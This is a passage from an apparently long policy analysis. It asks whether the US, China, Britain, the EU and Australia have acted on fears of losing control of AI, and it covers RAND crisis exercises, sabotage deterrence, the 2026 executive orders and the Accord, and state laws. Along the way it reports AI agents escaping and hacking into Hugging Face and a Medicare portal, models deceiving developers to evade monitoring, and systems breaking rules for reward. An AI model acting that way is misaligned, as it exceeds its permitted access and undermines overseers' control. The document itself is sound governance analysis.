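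The foreign governments would also have to decide whether they were under attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior American officials facing this problem. The players first had to advise the president on a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through networks worldwide. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought existing capabilities could not deal with such an agent and wanted a response plan, which they said the government had not prepared. RAND invented the agents' abilities, so the exercises are no evidence that such an attack is likely. They are better evidence of how officials might handle the crisis, in which a government could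 retaliate against the wrong country before the source was identified.

Washington could offer evidence that the escape was an accident. The developer could send other governments a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would help them recognise copies without giving them the model. It could also let foreign experts read its records of the escape. Damage in the United States would be evidence too. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 per cent chance that the agent is an American weapon. If an accident would hit American hospitals as hard as Chinese ones 80 per cent of the time, and a deliberate attack would do so only 20 per cent of the time, news that American hospitals were hit as hard should lower Beijing's estimate to about 10 per cent. An apology alone would lower it much less, because an attacker would apologise too.

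Any of this would be more believable if it were done quickly. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others. A similar convention for AI, of the kind CNAS recommended in 2018, could name the official in each country who would notify other governments and specify the evidence that must follow within a day.

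The threat of sabotage would make that call harder, because under MAIM a government that admits losing control of an AI also admits to running the kind of project its rivals have threatened to destroy. It might keep quiet for a few days and hope to fix the problem, while the number of copies in this example doubles each day. States that rely on sabotage therefore need to promise not to attack a country that reports an accident promptly and lets others help end it.

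## Have governments acted on this fear?

Officials in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and London have all acknowledged in writing the danger of losing control of AI. Written statements take little effort, so it helps to sort government responses into three grades. The first is stated concern, where officials name the danger in a speech, strategy or declaration. The second is measures that governments fund or require, such as research grants, tests, audits and reports. The third is binding limits, which forbid a dangerous project in advance or give somebody the power to stop it.

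Governments have stated concern about losing control of AI since at least November 2023, when the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration didn't commit either country to any specific action on these issues.

### Washington changes its mind twice

Two days before the declaration, President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to report to the government when they trained the most powerful models. Evading human control through deception was one of the dangerous abilities that could bring a model under the order.

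Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI directed the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could carry out malicious acts on its own, and whether it could automate the development of other models with that ability. The second check shows that officials were already thinking about AI that builds AI. But *National Security Memorandum on AI*, the copy in the AGORA database of AI policy, labels the memorandum as applying mainly to the government. The memorandum could not require companies to take the tests it ordered officials to offer.

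President Trump repealed many of Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026). The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

The AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (White House, July 2025), is the administration's main strategy document. It opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It also recommends a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The reason it gives is that nobody can reliably predict what an advanced model will do, which makes such models hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. A government could hold that view without fearing that an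 AI might escape, though the research would also be useful against loss of control.

Congress has shown more interest in the long-term danger than appears in the plan. The defence authorisation act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI, including artificial general intelligence. The committee must propose how the armed forces should adopt and govern such systems and manage their risks, and report by the end of January 2027. An earlier defence act made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Both provisions deal with AI that the armed forces use, and don't restrict what a company may build.

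### The orders of June 2026

Trump was due to sign a new order on AI on 21 May 2026 but called it off because he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a version on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency runs the classified tests that go with this review (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

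The executive order is mainly concerned with hacking, and came two months after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) treats the order as a sign that models with advanced cyber capabilities may need closer cooperation between companies and the state. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a turn towards a "more cautious, custodial stance", but notes that the order and a memorandum issued the same week are both presented as speeding up the adoption of AI. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

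A review before release would catch a dangerous product, but it comes late for an intelligence recursion, which would happen inside the company. Suppose a developer uses a new model for its own research for 90 days before releasing it, and officials see the model for the last 30. If the model sped up research tenfold, the company would make 20 months of ordinary progress in the 60 days before the review began.

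The largest developers accepted detailed terms for the reviews at a White House meeting in August. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the government has kept those terms from the public, which has annoyed smaller AI companies. There may be good reasons to hide the questions on a hacking test, but because the whole framework is hidden, neither American voters nor the Chinese government can tell whether officials test for loss of control at all.

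The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's voluntary scheme works as licensing in practice. A company that wants government contracts, or fears the president's displeasure, would hesitate to release a model after officials objected to it. But that pressure depends on who is president and on whether the company thinks a release is worth a dispute with the government. CGTN (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants the government to have the legal power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk".

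The memorandum of early June replaced Biden's and speeds up military use of AI. According to Fudan University, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations links one of the memorandum's clauses to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The clause is meant to limit a supplier's freedom to interrupt or change its models during national security missions without the government's approval. It could also hinder a developer that needed to switch off a misbehaving model quickly.

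### What the six companies promised

After the summer's escapes, Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the Accord uses the term for AI in general, so despite its title it isn't an agreement about systems vastly better than humans.

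*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure the problems they find get fixed.

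Two of these promises bear directly on loss of control. One is to monitor alignment, and the other is to make sure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which is what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The Accord also reaches further into the company than the June order does, because it covers training. But none of the four layers sets a point at which a company must stop. If an auditor found that a project's controls had failed, the company would decide for itself how to repair them and whether to continue in the meantime.

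The Accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) concludes that the Accord makes self-regulation Washington's official answer to the summer's safety failures. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

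Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards are set. That matters less if they spend January learning how each company works. But if the companies also write the standards, the auditors will be checking whether the companies follow rules they set for themselves.

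The Accord is best described as a measure that companies have promised to fund. Its value will depend heavily on whether auditors publish anything and on what happens to the first company that fails an audit.

### What American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose duties on AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The law lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the ways a catastrophe could happen. The larger companies must publish a plan for managing such risks, including the risk of models getting around oversight, and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attention to internal use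 is unusually relevant to loss of control, because a recursion, in which AI develops more capable AI, would involve a company using its models internally.

California also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but it defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, so OpenAI could probably have argued that it did not have to report either as a loss of control. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company with poor monitoring also gets more time.

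New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The bill the legislature first passed would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this binding limit. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which Morrison Foerster calls a first for an American state. Companies cannot opt out of these audits, as they can with the Accord's.

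The penalties are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and California can fine one up to $1 million for each violation. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that makes more than $500 million a year. A company worried about falling behind its rivals would hardly notice such a fine, though it might care about the publicity.

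These laws may not last. The administration has proposed a national policy that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted this policy without creating federal duties to replace the state ones, the United States would lose its main legal requirements on loss of control. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) instead proposes federal hazard levels that cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, with independent examiners stationed inside the companies.

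### What Beijing has written and done

Chinese officials have described loss of control more vividly than American ones. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published by a national standards committee in September 2024, described a possible future in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared developing AI without safety work to driving on a motorway when you aren't sure the brakes work.

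Companies can ignore the governance framework, though, because it is only guidance. China's binding 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to assess the security of services they offer to the public and register them with the state. Officials use these rules largely to control what chatbots say. The rules do not apply to research that a company keeps to itself, so they would not cover recursive self-improvement inside a company.

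The phrase "secure and controllable" appears often in Chinese policy documents, where it can mean that a technology does not depend on foreign suppliers or that it will not undermine the Communist Party. A system could be controllable in both senses and still be impossible to shut down, so the many official calls for controllable AI are much weaker evidence of the fear than the passage about AI seizing control from humans.

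Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not clearly racing to superintelligence. They note that neither the United States nor China has shown the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or behaving as though it wanted to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors sell AI and gain from the alarm.

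Official plans fit this reading. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry and public services, with targets for how widely people use it by 2027 and 2030. A government planning a sudden dash for superintelligence would probably care less about such targets. *The Week in AI Governance*, by thezvi, describes the international action plan that China issued in July 2025 as almost entirely general statements about AI capabilities, infrastructure and wider use.

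Still, the absence of a race is weak evidence of fear. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, partly because of American export controls, so it might be holding back for lack of chips. If its leaders were racing, they would also have good reason to keep quiet about it. China's behavior with a much larger supply of chips would be better evidence than its current statements. On the public evidence, Rendall and colleagues are probably right that no national dash is under way, but that does not show that Beijing would refuse to start one.

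### What the two governments have said to each other

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement about control from the two governments that matter most, but it has no means of verification and concerns a decision that neither leader wanted to give up.

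More recent contacts have dealt partly with competition. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article written before Xi's planned visit to Washington in September, noted that Xi had expressed interest in a joint effort on AI governance. It urged Trump to use the visit to seek a treaty against reckless competition and the loss of control. Xi's interest is still only stated concern, and would mean more if it came with an offer to let inspectors in.

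Trump has been publicly hostile to international control, as in his speech to the UN that September. He could still make a deal with Xi that he did not see as global regulation. MIRI's drafters proposed a staged approach that would begin with modest steps of this sort.

### Britain, Europe and Australia

Britain has paid for research on loss of control. It gave £100 million to a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests leading models, studies whether they could copy themselves or get around their controls, and leads an international fund for alignment research that started with more than £15 million. After an accident of its own, the institute issued an incident report in 2026, which Rendall and colleagues cite among their evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward.

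The British institute depends on companies' cooperation, and neither it nor its American counterpart can stop a release. According to the newsletter Superintelligence, Microsoft signed pre-release review agreements with both institutes on the same day, and the British agreement was deliberately broader.

The European Union comes closest to a binding limit. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must examine, and describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

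Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, restrict a model's sale in Europe or order its withdrawal. But these powers cover only models on the European market. If an American or Chinese company kept a dangerous model in its own data centre at home, the Commission could do little to stop it. The Act also exempts purely military systems.

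Australia's *National AI Plan* of December 2025 set aside an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails. After OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, Information Age reported in November 2026, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that the government was preparing tougher rules. A plan for rules is still only stated concern, although this one follows an actual intrusion. Australia can punish an American company that operates there, but it would need Washington's help to inspect the company's training runs in America.

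### Who could say no?

The table sets out which of these measures would let an official stop a dangerous project.

| Measure | Compulsory? | Does it reach models inside the company? | Can officials stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | No | For up to 30 days before release | No |
| White House Accord | No | Yes, including during training | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, through reports on internal use | No, but the state can fine companies that break the reporting rules |
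| British institute | No | If the company agrees | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Mainly covers models on the European market | They can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe |
| China's 2023 rules | Yes | No | They can stop a public service |

These measures would not let officials stop a recursion inside a company. The ones that cover internal work give officials no power to halt it, and the ones that include such a power apply mainly to products. Governments could still intervene in an emergency, since the United States and China both have wide powers over companies on their territory, but officials would have to decide to use those powers during the crisis, without rules or practice.

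Companies and think tanks have asked governments to do more. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) cites "the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" and calls for compulsory government tests before the most advanced models are released. It also calls for a debate about whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft sells AI and might gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford, but it has less obvious reason to ask for limits on what it may build itself. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to require companies to be open about how they manage the risks of automated AI research, and to give the American testing centre at least $84 million a year. By comparison, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on quickly bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*.

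### A motive, or something added afterwards?

Much of US AI policy would make sense even if AI could never escape human control, so it is weak evidence that the government is acting on a fear of losing control. Testing models for hacking ability would still be useful, because criminals and rival states can misuse an obedient model. The same is true of chip controls and better security for model weights.

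The Accord's promise about unintended hacking would not make sense without the fear of losing control, because it concerns models doing what nobody asked. Mascellino notes that the promise followed disclosures by three of the signatories. The fear is also needed to explain California's rule on models that get around oversight, the EU's category of risk and Britain's alignment fund. So the fear does motivate governments, and in the United States this motive has grown since the escapes of summer 2026.

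Giving up a competitive advantage because of the fear would be stronger evidence that a government had acted on it, and the federal record here is poor. Rendall and colleagues quote remarks from that same September in which Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised to stay ahead of China. They think his administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. On the day of the Accord, Vance praised the preference for working with companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating technological primacy as a matter of national security lets the administration oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

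Some evidence points the other way. Trump signed the June order twelve days after calling off a signing for fear of harming America's lead, and a 30-day review does place some burden on companies. His administration has also allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as evidence that it has not raced consistently. But selling chips to a rival helps Nvidia and does nothing for safety. The sales show that commerce can outweigh competition with China, but they don't show whether fear of losing control could do the same.

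American officials have mostly justified restrictions on chips by citing China's military ambitions. If loss of control were a mere pretext for them, they would have cited it often. In federal policy, the fear has usually accompanied measures that officials wanted for other reasons. It has had more influence of its own in California, the European Union and Britain, whose governments do not expect to win a race to superintelligence themselves. California is unusual among them because it imposed duties on AI companies even though most of the leading American ones are based there, but the duties were light enough not to slow them much.

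The strategists' argument implies that leaders who believed a runaway AI threatened their own country's survival should be willing to accept limits at home in exchange for limits abroad. The United States has not offered that trade for advanced AI in its main strategies. Its leaders may not share the fear, or they may share it but not trust China to keep a bargain, which would be a trust dilemma. An outside observer would see no offer in either case, but the leaders' public statements fit the first explanation better.

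### Is sabotage anybody's official policy?

The American strategies do not threaten to sabotage foreign AI projects. Biden's memorandum concentrated on American leadership, security and testing. Trump's Action Plan would hold rivals back mainly by denying them chips and building faster. Rendall and colleagues discuss attacks on a rival's AI programme as a question scholars dispute, and the works they cite on it come from academics and think tanks. As far as these documents show, MAIM has been proposed to governments, but none has announced it as policy.

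Iran has come closest to making a public threat, with its video about the Stargate campus in the Emirates. But Iran was already at war and did not offer to spare the campus if its owners gave up a dangerous kind of research, so the threat could not have worked as MAIM is supposed to.

The United States has a general doctrine that could cover sabotage of foreign AI projects. Under the policy of "defending forward", which the Pentagon adopted in 2018, the military disrupts hostile cyber activity at its source, including in foreign networks and in peacetime. An administration might stretch this policy to cover a foreign project in which AI recursively improves itself, by arguing that the project would soon produce an overwhelming cyberweapon. However, the policy was written for hackers who were already attacking, and training a model is not an attack.

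Governments may have secret plans, as they did with Stuxnet. Hendrycks and Khoja would expect intelligence agencies to be preparing similar plans against AI projects, and it would be surprising if none were. IFP, a well-informed group, is still urging American agencies to improve their collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI development, which suggests it thinks they are not yet watching closely enough.

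A secret plan has the same weakness as completely secret sabotage, because a rival can only guess at an unstated threat. Supporters of MAIM can reply that Chinese and American leaders already assume the worst of each other's hackers. That assumption gives them a reason to improve their security, but they still don't know which kinds of AI research would provoke an attack.
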